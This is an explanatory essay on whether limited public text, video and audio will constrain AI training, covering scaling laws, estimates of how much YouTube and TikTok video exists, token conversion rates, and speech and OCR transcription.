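# Will a limited supply of video and audio data constrain future language and vision models?

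## What would it mean to run out of training data?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, mostly written by people and posted on the public web. Vision and speech models learn in a similar way from photographs, video and sound recordings. Developers have improved all of these models partly by training them on more data every year. The text datasets behind leading models have more than doubled in size each year, while the amount of public text grows far more slowly. The best-known forecast is that a single training run will use all the usable public text between 2026 and 2032. Video and audio are an obvious source of more data, but video and speech models also need them and may face shortages of their own.

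The effect of a data shortage would depend on how much models improve when trained on more data. Researchers have measured this in some detail for text.

### How data lowers a model's error

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to improve its predictions. The average prediction error is called the loss. A lower loss usually goes with better results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, though the correlation is loose.

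A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to the size of the model, the amount of data and the computation that training takes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at Google's laboratory DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

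Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by limited data. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, with diminishing returns.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and showed that the published constants fitted them badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and rounding had made the fit worse. The paper came from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and produced most of the forecasts below. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. At that value of b, each doubling of the data removes about 22 percent of the data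 penalty.

Two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, took about the same amount of computation to train. The refitted formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Nearly three quarters of Gopher's loss above the minimum achievable with unlimited data and model size comes from too little training data. Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size but was trained on more data, has a lower loss. The difference in loss looks small, but Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

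Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), is roughly C = 6ND, since each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token. On a fixed budget, then, a bigger model has to read less. To find the best split, replace D in the loss formula with C/(6N) and look for the N that gives the lowest loss. The best N turns out to grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). Because a and b are almost equal, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, both grow with roughly the square root of compute and the ratio between them hardly moves. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and a model with this split is compute-optimal. Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives the amount of data that a compute budget calls for:

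D = √(20C/6)

Gopher's compute budget was 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Multiplying that by 20 and dividing by six gives 1.92 × 10²⁴, and the square root is about 1.4 trillion tokens. Dividing the number of tokens by 20 gives a model of about 70 billion parameters. These match Chinchilla's token and parameter counts, as expected, since the rule comes from the same experiments.

So a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, which most developers had followed until then, it would have called for only about three times as much. Much of the worry about running out of text dates from that change in scaling laws.

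The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the square-root relationship. DeepMind's original constants implied about 70, which conflicted with the paper's other two methods, but Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got about 20. They also cite work in which cleaner data lowered the best ratio. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a variant of the formula that predicts the loss of unseen training runs more accurately in most of its comparisons.

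### What runs out, and what happens then

The data stock is all the data of a given kind that exists, whether or not anyone has trained on it. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, held about 500 trillion tokens of text, not counting duplicates. It put the stock at perhaps 3,000 trillion with private text included. Dataset size is the number of distinct tokens that a developer collects for one training run. The largest known datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens.

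Comparing those two numbers directly would be misleading, because much of the web is not worth training on. Filtering for FineWeb, a collection of web text, removed about 85 percent of the original tokens. But models can also benefit from training on good text more than once. The forecasts depend on the effective stock, which adjusts for both filtering and repetition. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

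In these forecasts, running out of training data means that the dataset for a single training run has grown as large as the effective stock. Later models can still train on the same data, but from then on datasets of that kind can grow only as fast as people produce new material, and compute is no longer the main limit on progress.

Developers could still build larger models and train them on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. In the loss formula, the data penalty at 300 trillion tokens stays at about 0.01 however many parameters a developer adds, while the size penalty shrinks towards zero. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that undertraining could match the gain from up to 100 times more compute under normal scaling before levelling off. That is a little over three years of progress at the recent pace, with training compute growing about fourfold a year.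 This progress would be expensive, because large models cost more to run and the last part of the gain needs enormous ones. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, made a similar point about efficiency in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024), saying that when data is short, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

### The forecasts for text

Within months of the Chinchilla paper, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist combined its scaling law with a rough count of high-quality text and concluded that there was enough to train a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) then forecast the year in which training datasets would reach the size of the available stock. It made one projection by extending the historical trend in dataset size and another by applying the compute-optimal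 rule to expected compute.

For high-quality text, they counted books, scientific papers, computer code, news, Wikipedia and selected web pages, and estimated a total of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest datasets already held 2 trillion words. At the median, both projections of dataset size reached the total stock in 2024, and they concluded that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Text of any quality would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. But *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), their summary of the paper, gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They got that number by polling some of their own team.

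Demand for training data grew about as much as the 2022 forecast predicted, but the forecast's estimate of supply was too low. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That is more than the central estimate of the stock of high-quality text, and it came in the predicted year.

Two findings from 2023 explain most of the error. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than hand-picked collections of books and papers. The web is far bigger than those collections, so this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model could make several passes over the same data without much harm, which increased the effective supply another two to five times. Together, the two corrections raise the old estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens to between 100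 and 250 trillion, near the 300 trillion that Epoch AI published in 2024.

The 2024 version of the paper projects that datasets growing 2.4 times a year will use the full stock by a median date of 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. It also projects that a training run could use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 410 trillion tokens, somewhat more than the effective stock. A run matched to 300 trillion tokens would use 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and compute growing fourfold a year would rise from that level to 5 × 10²⁸ in less than six months.

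Developers mostly don't follow the compute-optimal rule, although all of this assumes they do. The rule minimizes loss for a given training budget, but a company also pays for every answer its model gives, and a smaller model costs less to run. It can therefore make sense to overtrain a smaller model, which means training it on more data than the rule prescribes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

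Overtraining brings the shortage closer, but at fixed compute the need for data grows only with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters. A developer who raises that ratio from 20 to 2,000 trains a model a tenth the size on ten times as much data. If compute quadruples each year, the compute-optimal dataset doubles each year, so a tenfold increase in data makes the shortage arrive a little over three years earlier. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers will be using the full stock of data by 2025 if they overtrain a hundredfold, and by 2027 if they overtrain fivefold.

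Developers of the largest models seem to be nearer the modest figure. The Epoch AI database of training runs lists 30 trillion tokens and 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta previewed in April 2025. Under the rule, that much compute would call for about 13 trillion tokens and a larger model. Measured in tokens per parameter, Meta overtrained Behemoth roughly fivefold. The comparison is approximate because the figure of 20 tokens per parameter applies to models that use all their parameters on every token, and Behemoth does not.

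Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, leaves the 2024 forecast roughly unchanged. It puts the stock of public human-written text at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens. Datasets grow 2.7 times a year, and at that rate the largest training runs could use the whole stock before 2030, sooner if developers overtrain. Unlike the 2024 forecast, the report also raises the possibility that datasets of human text will grow more slowly than this trend implies, because developers now put more of their compute into training models to reason, which needs little human-written text. For DeepSeek's R1 model, tens of millions of tokens from people led to trillions that the model generated itself.

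Epoch AI's own database has a third growth rate, 3.7 times a year, which covers language models back to 2010. The choice of rate matters less than one might think. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. Starting from there, datasets would reach 300 trillion at the end of 2026 with the fastest of the three rates and in autumn 2027 with the slowest. Uncertainty about the stock weighs more. At 2.4 times a year, the gap between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens is worth more than two and a half years. (The same database has an odd entry of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Its smaller sibling, released the same day, has 23 trillion, so the larger number is hard to take at face value.)

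Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) argues that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. In the essay's view, AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more good internet text, but the overall pace held up thanks to new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. The essay makes these claims briefly and without measurements, but they fit the scaling law, which suggests that each improvement should take more resources well before progress stops, if it ever does.

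### Two different shortages

Video and audio enter this story in two ways, and an answer about one may not carry over to the other.

Video and audio might be able to replace the missing text in language model training. A developer could transcribe the speech in recordings and train on the words, or train directly on the pictures and sound and hope for transfer, a gain in language ability from training on another kind of data. The number of hours of video matters little for this purpose if most of them contain few useful words and training on them adds nothing that a language model could not learn from text.

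The other question is whether vision, video and speech models will run short of their own kind of data. Footage of waves on an empty beach is useful for training a video generator but provides no text, while a lecture filmed with one fixed camera provides many words but little visual information. Video could therefore be a poor substitute for text even if video models had plenty of data. Speech models for a language with few recordings could also run short, however much English audio there was.

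The methods for text also carry over imperfectly. The 2022 paper forecast that image data would run out between 2030 and 2060, but Villalobos and colleagues trusted this forecast less than the one for text. Images come in different resolutions, so the number of tokens in a picture depends on how a developer chooses to encode it, and no scaling law for vision was as well established as the one for text.

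## How much video, image and audio material exists, and how many tokens is it worth?

The value of video, images and audio as training data depends on how much exists and how many tokens a model gets from each image or second of recording. Researchers have measured the amount fairly well for YouTube but only roughly for everything else. The number of tokens per second is closer to a guess, and plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100.

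### Counting YouTube's videos

For most of its history YouTube gave no count of its videos, so researchers, mostly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated the number by guessing web addresses. Every video's address ends in an 11-character identifier. Each of the first ten characters can be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols, and the last can take 16 values. That allows 64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴ identifiers, about 18.4 quintillion. YouTube appears to assign them at random, so multiplying 18.4 quintillion by the share of random guesses that hit a video gives an estimate of the number of videos.

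Zuckerman's *How big is YouTube?* (2023) compares this to dialling random telephone numbers. If an area code has ten million possible numbers and one call in a hundred connects, about 100,000 of the numbers are in use.

With 14 billion videos on YouTube, a randomly guessed video identifier is valid about once in 1.3 billion tries. The researchers improved these odds by using YouTube's search engine, which ignores capitalization, so one search covers roughly 32,000 identifiers. Even then, a university computing cluster needed months to find about 10,000 videos (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026, *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*). McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Dialing for Videos*. The group also used this sample to test a faster method from 2011 that finds only identifiers containing a hyphen. The two methods gave similar results, and the faster one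 produces a new sample in a few hours, according to *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026).

The group's first estimate, based on data from 2022, was 10 billion public videos. It was out of date when the paper appeared, and the researchers soon raised it to about 14 billion in a summary for the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure. By mid-2024 their estimate was 15 billion.

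In April 2025, YouTube announced for its twentieth birthday that it had "over 20 billion uploaded videos", which provided a good test of the method. The researchers reran their estimate the next day and got 19.4 billion. They count only public videos, and YouTube did not say whether its total includes private or deleted ones, so a slightly lower number is about what one would expect.

For training data, total length matters more than the number of videos. In a 2024 report on the limits to larger training runs, Epoch AI multiplied 14 billion videos by an average of 615 seconds and got 8.6 trillion seconds. For mid-2024, Zuckerman and McGrady give 15 billion videos averaging 558 seconds, for a total of 8.4 trillion seconds, or 2.3 billion hours.

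The estimated number of YouTube videos rose by a billion while their average length fell, more likely because of sampling error than a real change. A count based on 10,000 hits has a random error of only about 1 percent, but a few videos that run for many hours can shift the average length considerably. The 615-second average may also come from an older sample than the count of 14 billion. Either way, the two estimates of total duration differ by only 3 percent.

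### Twice the videos, hardly any more hours

More recently, the research firm Omdia counted 29 billion videos on YouTube at the end of December 2025, with a combined length of 280,000 years, as Cyprus Mail reported. That is 8.8 trillion seconds, or 2.45 billion hours.

| Estimate | Videos | Average length | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 14 billion | 615 seconds | 8.6 trillion seconds |
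| Zuckerman and McGrady, mid-2024 | 15 billion | 558 seconds | 8.4 trillion seconds |
| Omdia, December 2025 | 29 billion | 305 seconds | 8.8 trillion seconds |

So the number of videos roughly doubled while the total hours barely changed. An obvious reason is Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, which according to IBC make up over 90 percent of new uploads in Omdia's research. Because they are so short, they add little to the total hours even when there are many of them.

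But Shorts probably don't explain all of it. For the number of videos to grow from 15 to 29 billion while their total length grew by under 0.5 trillion seconds, the added videos must have averaged about 33 seconds. If one in ten of them was an ordinary upload of 558 seconds, those alone would have added almost 0.8 trillion seconds.

YouTube's upload rate gives another check on these totals. Its press page reported more than 500 hours of video uploaded per minute in early 2024, which comes to 263 million hours, or 0.95 trillion seconds, a year. At that pace, the mid-2024 total of 8.4 trillion seconds would have grown to about 9.8 trillion by the end of 2025, a tenth more than Omdia's total. Deleted videos could account for part of the gap.

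Omdia's count, on the other hand, looks high. YouTube said in spring 2025 that people uploaded over 20 million videos a day. At that rate, the total would have grown from 20 billion in April to about 25 billion by the end of December, but Omdia's figure is 29 billion. Uploads may have sped up, or Omdia may include private videos that the Amherst researchers leave out. Neither news report explains how Omdia got its numbers, and the count and the length could even come from different sources.

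An upload rate of 500 hours a minute at least fits the move towards shorter videos. Zuckerman estimates that people posted over 4 billion videos in 2023, which would have averaged about 240 seconds at that rate. Twenty million videos a day would average 130 seconds, a believable length if nine in ten are Shorts. A total of 9 or 10 trillion seconds, growing by about a tenth each year, seems to fit most of this evidence. The rest of this section uses Omdia's 8.8 trillion, and an error of 10 or 20 percent makes little difference to what follows.

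### Video outside YouTube

TikTok is the only other large platform with a comparable measurement. Its identifiers contain the time of posting. This let Steel, Ruths and colleagues (*Just Another Hour on TikTok*, 2025) generate and request nearly every possible identifier for one full hour in April 2024, and for one minute of every hour across a day. From these samples they estimated that users made 269 million posts that day. The videos they collected lasted about 20 seconds on average.

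That is roughly 5.5 billion seconds a day and 2 trillion a year, twice what YouTube receives at 500 hours a minute. But much of it does not stay public. Users had created about 12 million posts in the sampled hour, and Steel and colleagues could still retrieve only 5 million. About 23 percent of posts no longer existed and another 23 percent had become private. If the same share survives all year, TikTok's public collection grows by about 0.9 trillion seconds a year, close to YouTube's rate. However, a single day in April is weak evidence for a whole year, and the missing posts could differ in length from the rest.

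Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds about 10 trillion seconds of video, only 1.4 trillion more than its estimate for YouTube alone. Two years of TikTok uploads at the 2024 rate would exceed that difference. TikTok isn't officially available in China, so neither platform's figures include what people there post on Chinese services. The total for public video is therefore probably well above 10 trillion seconds, but nobody has measured it.

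### Pictures, podcasts, music and voice messages

The random-address method has no equivalent for images. Epoch AI's report estimates that there are about 10 trillion, based on one trillion photographs a year over an assumed ten years. Villalobos and colleagues, citing the same source in the same year, give the annual rate as "a couple trillion". They add that this fits an average of about 100 pictures per person per year, but for 8 billion people that average would give 0.8 trillion.

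The bigger weakness is that the estimate counts all photographs taken, not just those posted online. Many never leave the phone, and many of those that do are near-copies of one another. The estimate leaves out images not made with a camera, such as diagrams, drawings and screenshots, but ten trillion could still easily be several times too high as a count of images on the public web.

The estimate for podcasts starts from the Podcast Index, which lists 143 million episodes. At about 40 minutes each, they come to 350 billion seconds. The average length is the weak point of this estimate. Epoch AI's report assumes 10 minutes per episode in another note, which would cut the total to under 90 billion seconds. Some of these recordings are also on YouTube.

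Music adds very little to the total. Spotify has 100 million songs, which at four minutes each last 24 billion seconds, less than 0.3 percent of the total length of YouTube's videos. This counts only Spotify's catalogue, but even ten times as much music would be less than 3 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that there are between 500 billion and 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't duplicate other material. Podcasts and music account for about 375 billion seconds, and the rest is an allowance for recordings that Epoch doesn't itemise.

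Private voice messages could be far larger than any of these, but the published estimate seems to contain a mistake. Epoch AI's report assumes WhatsApp users send 7 billion voice notes a year, for a total of 1 to 10 trillion seconds over ten years. Meta's *New Voice Message Features on WhatsApp* (2022) gives the figure as 7 billion a day, 365 times as many. Nobody seems to have published an average length, but even at five seconds each, one year of messages would last about 13 trillion seconds, longer than everything on YouTube. WhatsApp encrypts the messages end to end, so a developer can't simply collect them.

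### How a picture or a second of sound becomes tokens

An encoder has to create the tokens for a picture, because pictures don't come in ready-made pieces the way text comes in words. In a common design, a neural network divides the picture into a grid of small squares and represents each square with one token from a codebook, a fixed list that it learned during training. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from the tokens, and developers train the two together until the copy looks close to the original.

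The number of tokens in an image depends on how finely the encoder divides it and how closely the reconstruction must match the original. Chameleon, Meta's 2024 model, uses 1,024 tokens for a 512-by-512-pixel image, or one for each 16-by-16 square. Another encoder from the same year uses 32 tokens for a 256-by-256 image. In June 2024, OpenAI charged GPT-4o users for 255 text tokens per 512-by-512 image, but that price may not match the number of tokens the encoder produces. All of these rates are more than two years old.

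Codebooks also differ in size, and a token from a long list can carry more information than one from a short list. Epoch AI corrects for this by counting bits. Picking one entry out of 2¹⁶, a typical vocabulary for a text model, takes 16 bits. The 32-token encoder has a codebook of 2¹¹ entries, so each of its tokens takes 11 bits, and a picture comes to

32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

An encoder from 2023 with 256 tokens and a codebook of 2¹⁸ gives 256 × 18/16 = 288 tokens, which Epoch AI rounds to 290 and uses as the top of its range. The bottom, 2 tokens, comes from Henighan and colleagues (2020), who estimated that a picture gives a model about two or three words' worth of information beyond what a description of the picture already contains. Their pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of an icon, so 2 tokens is surely too low for an ordinary photograph.

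Epoch AI's report uses the compact encoder's 22 tokens for its central estimate. Villalobos and colleagues use 30, the geometric mean of about three tokens, from the same 2020 study, and the hundreds of tokens in typical encoders. Both figures are near the middle of much the same wide range (the geometric mean of 2 and 290 is about 24), so their closeness should not be read as agreement between two measurements. Chameleon's 1,024 tokens are outside that range, although Epoch AI calls that model the most straightforward example.

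Counting bits has its own problem, because the space a token takes up is different from how much a model can learn from it. A text token takes 16 bits to store, but text is predictable, and Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 corresponds to only about 2.8 bits of uncertainty per token. Image tokens are partly predictable too. The conversion works only if predictability reduces the information in both kinds of token by about the same factor, and Epoch AI gives no evidence on whether it does. It calls its range "an extremely rough guess".

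Converting video to tokens requires deciding how many pictures to count per second. Epoch AI and Villalobos and colleagues both treat a second of video as worth at most one picture. File sizes give this some support, since an hour of high-definition video takes up about 1 GB, or less than 0.3 MB per second, while a single high-resolution photograph takes about 2 MB. Video compresses well because most frames are nearly the same as the one before. The lower limit of 2 tokens per second is roughly the rate at which a slow speaker produces words, and it includes nothing for the picture.

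Counting one frame a second is reasonable for a lecture or a conversation, but it loses most of the movement in a football match, because ordinary video has 24 frames a second or more. A model that generates video has to learn that movement, so even 290 tokens a second might be too few for it.

Similarly, a neural audio encoder cuts the signal into short slices and describes each with codebook entries, from which a decoder rebuilds the sound. According to Epoch AI, such encoders produce good quality at under 1,500 bits per second. At 16 bits per text token, that is at most about 94 tokens a second. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, so a transcript needs only 2 to 3 tokens a second. The other 90 or so tokens carry the speaker's voice, accent and tone, and any background sounds. A speech model needs much of this information, but a language model may need very little of it.

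### What 8.8 trillion seconds comes to

The conversion itself is a single multiplication. These are the results for YouTube's 8.8 trillion seconds:

| Tokens per second | Basis for the rate | Tokens on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slow speech, with nothing for the picture | 18 trillion |
| 22 | One frame a second, 32-token encoder | 194 trillion |
| 30 | One frame a second, midpoint used by Villalobos and colleagues | 264 trillion |
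| 290 | One frame a second, 256-token encoder | 2.6 quadrillion |
| 1,024 | One frame a second, Chameleon's encoder | 9 quadrillion |

The indexed web has 500 trillion tokens of text. YouTube is worth 4 percent of that at the lowest rate in the table, 40 percent at 22 tokens per second, and five times as much at 290. These figures are before filtering, which may remove a larger share of video than of text. The choice of token rate affects the estimate far more than the dispute over whether YouTube has 8.4 or 9.8 trillion seconds of video.

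A higher token rate doesn't necessarily help a developer. Switching from the 32-token encoder to Chameleon's would multiply the number of tokens on YouTube by more than 40 without adding any video. Much of the increase would be repeated detail, and the model would need more compute to process it. Epoch AI expects encoders to become more efficient, which would reduce the number of tokens in the stock without changing its content.

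For this reason, no single rate suits every purpose. The low end of the table is probably more appropriate for someone who wants video to replace text, because the extra tokens in a rate of 290 rather than 2 are likely to contain little language. The high end is more appropriate for a video generator.

In its scaling report, Epoch AI counts 22 tokens for each of 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which gives 440 trillion tokens, reported as roughly 400 trillion. This calculation doesn't support the report's further claims that images and video might each contribute as much as text, and that training runs could be ten times larger than with text alone. Adding 440 trillion tokens to 500 trillion tokens of text nearly doubles the data. Under the compute-optimal rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so this allows a run about 3.5 times larger. A tenfold increase needs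 about three times the data, so images and video would each have to supply around 500 trillion tokens.

In contrast, the report lowers its estimate by leaving soundtracks out of the audio total, on the grounds that a video's sound largely repeats what the picture shows. That may be true of waves on a beach, but when someone talks to a camera, their words mostly don't appear on screen. At 94 tokens a second, YouTube's soundtracks would come to about 830 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as its pictures at 22 tokens a second. The report estimates that public audio outside video comes to only 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

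### Checking the estimate of 1,350 trillion

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the token value of all the video on the web, and their answer was 1,350 trillion. Their 2024 paper explains the calculation in an appendix. YouTube receives 500 hours of video a minute, which they round to 1 trillion seconds a year. They assume ten years of uploads at that rate and 30 tokens per second. This should give

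1 trillion × 10 × 30 = 300 trillion tokens

for YouTube, but the paper has 100 trillion.

The calculation probably used 10 tokens per second instead of the stated 30. With the unrounded 0.946 trillion seconds a year and 10 tokens per second, ten years of YouTube comes to 94.6 trillion tokens. Dividing this by 0.07, the next step in the paper, gives 1,351 trillion, almost exactly the published total. At 30 tokens per second, the total for all video would be about 4,300 trillion, roughly three times larger.

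The figure of 0.07 is YouTube's share of web traffic. Villalobos and colleagues assume that YouTube also holds 7 percent of all video, which makes the full stock about 14 times as large as YouTube's. They concede that this may not be exactly true, and there are two good reasons to doubt it. Much of the other 93 percent of traffic goes to search engines, shops, news sites and other pages with little or no video. Traffic also depends on what people watch, and hardly at all on how much a site stores. In Omdia's research, the most popular 1 percent of YouTube videos receive 91 percent of the viewing time.

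Epoch AI's scaling report draws the opposite conclusion from the same 7 percent. It argues that because YouTube has such a large share of traffic, the total amount of video online is probably not much greater than what YouTube holds. The other publication uses that share to support a total about 14 times YouTube's size. TikTok's numbers suggest that Epoch AI's estimate is too low, but they don't come close to justifying a factor of 14.

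The errors in the 2024 paper partly cancel. At 30 tokens per second, its published total of 1,350 trillion tokens corresponds to 45 trillion seconds of video, about five times what YouTube holds. That is high but conceivable once TikTok, Chinese platforms and smaller sites are included. Correcting only the arithmetic would raise the implied amount to more than 140 trillion seconds, 16 times what YouTube holds, which is much harder to believe. The published total may be closer to the truth than the corrected one, provided that 30 tokens per second is roughly right.

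## How much new text can be extracted from recordings and scanned pages?

Most of the tokens in an estimate for YouTube represent pictures and sound, which a developer who is short of text may not want. The developer can instead extract the words, using speech recognition software to transcribe recordings and text recognition software to copy the writing from images of pages. Both are now cheap and accurate enough for huge collections, though a recording contains far fewer words than its length might suggest.

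### How Whisper turns sound into text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts.

Whisper processes sound in 30-second pieces. It first converts each piece into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands every hundredth of a second. An encoder turns this chart into a more compact representation, and a decoder uses this to produce the transcript one token at a time. The decoder works much like a language model, except that each prediction depends on the sound as well as the words so far. It first identifies the language or marks the piece as containing no speech. It can also predict when each phrase begins and ends, and for long recordings the software uses those times to set where the next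 piece starts.

The transcripts needed a lot of cleaning. Many of those online came from older speech recognition programs, and Whisper would have learned to imitate their output. Radford and colleagues therefore removed transcripts that showed signs of being machine-made, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also checked that each transcript was in the same language as its recording. After training a first version, they inspected by hand the large sources on which it made the most errors, and found more machine-made captions, as well as transcripts that covered only part of the speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this approach weak supervision, which means training on a very large and varied set of imperfect examples instead of a small, carefully checked one.

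The usual measure of transcription accuracy is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in a correct transcript. An improved version of the largest Whisper model had an error rate of 2.7 percent on clearly read audiobooks, 4 percent on TED talks, 17.6 percent on one set of telephone calls and 36.4 percent on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. The recordings themselves cause some of these errors. When Radford and colleagues gave 25 varied recordings to professional transcription services, the most accurate service, which used computer assistance, had an error rate only 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. Whisper is now four years old, so a developer could probably get lower error rates today.

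### What a million hours of YouTube yields

A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald carried in April 2024, reported that OpenAI had used up the reputable English text on the internet and built Whisper to get more from YouTube. A team that included the company's president, Greg Brockman, transcribed over a million hours of videos, and OpenAI used the text to train GPT-4. Some employees had discussed whether this might break YouTube's rules.

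The account comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the work. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that each of its models has "a unique data set". Five people told the reporters that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos for its models, and Google acknowledged training on some YouTube content under agreements with creators.

A million hours sounds like a lot, but it contains little text. At 100 to 160 words a minute and 0.8 of a word per token, speech gives:

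100 / 60 / 0.8 = 2.1 tokens per second

160 / 60 / 0.8 = 3.3 tokens per second

A million hours is 3.6 billion seconds, or between 7.5 and 12 billion tokens of transcript. That would add less than 0.1 percent to the 15 trillion tokens of web text described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). It is 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the three trillion words that the reporters give as the upper end for leading chatbots at the time. If OpenAI did this, it makes more sense as a way to get conversation, which the web lacks, than as a way to get more text.

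OpenAI's million hours were only about 0.04 percent of YouTube. If someone were talking throughout all 8.8 trillion seconds of YouTube video, transcribing it would yield 18 to 29 trillion tokens. That is less than the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba trained Qwen3, and it would add 4 to 6 percent to the roughly 500 trillion on the indexed web. The real yield must be lower, because many videos consist of music, game footage or people doing things without speaking. The conversion also assumes English, and other languages have different speaking rates and numbers of tokens per word.

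Podcasts are nearly all talk, but there are far fewer hours of them. The 350 billion seconds in the Podcast Index would give 0.7 to 1.2 trillion tokens. A footnote in Epoch AI's scaling report gives a much lower figure of 2.7 billion tokens, based on 30 million podcasts from one year at 10 minutes each and 3 tokens a second. Those inputs should give 54 billion, 20 times as much. The error doesn't affect the report's conclusions, since 54 billion tokens is still tiny compared with the text on the web.

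### How software reads a page

Documents are the other large source of text that ordinary web datasets leave out. Many are PDFs, a format designed to make a page look the same on every screen and printer. A PDF stores single characters with their positions and doesn't record which paragraph follows which (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, *olmOCR*, 2025). A program that reads straight across a two-column article will mix the columns together. Text is even harder to extract from a scanned page, which is only a picture.

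There are roughly three ways to extract text from a page. The one that needs the least computation is to read the stored characters and guess the structure from their size and position. An ordinary processor can do this at ten or more pages a second, but the method fails on scans. A more thorough method uses a small neural network to find the headings, columns and tables, then fits the stored characters into them. The third is to have a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, write out the text from a picture of the page.

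olmOCR, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, takes the third approach with some help from the first. It turns the page into an image of about 1,000 tokens. If the PDF contains digital text, the software adds some of that text and its coordinates to the model's input, which makes the model less likely to invent words. A model with 7 billion parameters then writes the page out in natural reading order. Poznanski and colleagues trained it on about 260,000 pages that GPT-4o had transcribed. It costs about $190 to process a million pages, against $6,240 with GPT-4o itself. A successor, *olmOCR 2* (2025), followed eight months later.

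In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tried to represent pages of text with as few image tokens as possible. Their encoder divides a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 squares and compresses them to 256 tokens, from which a small language model reconstructs the text. The output is about 97 percent accurate when the page has no more than ten times as many text tokens as image tokens. At twenty times, accuracy falls to about 60 percent. One A100, a data-centre processor Nvidia introduced in 2020, can read more than 200,000 pages a day, and 160 of them can read 33 million.

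### How much text the documents contain

The largest public collection made from PDFs is Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), with more than 3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had already used nearly all the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. PDFs make up only about 0.6 percent of the files there, but they tend to be long and dense. Many were incomplete because Common Crawl cut off every file at 1 megabyte for years. The team tried to download 303 million of these again from their original addresses, but many of the links were dead, and it ended up with 137 million usable files.

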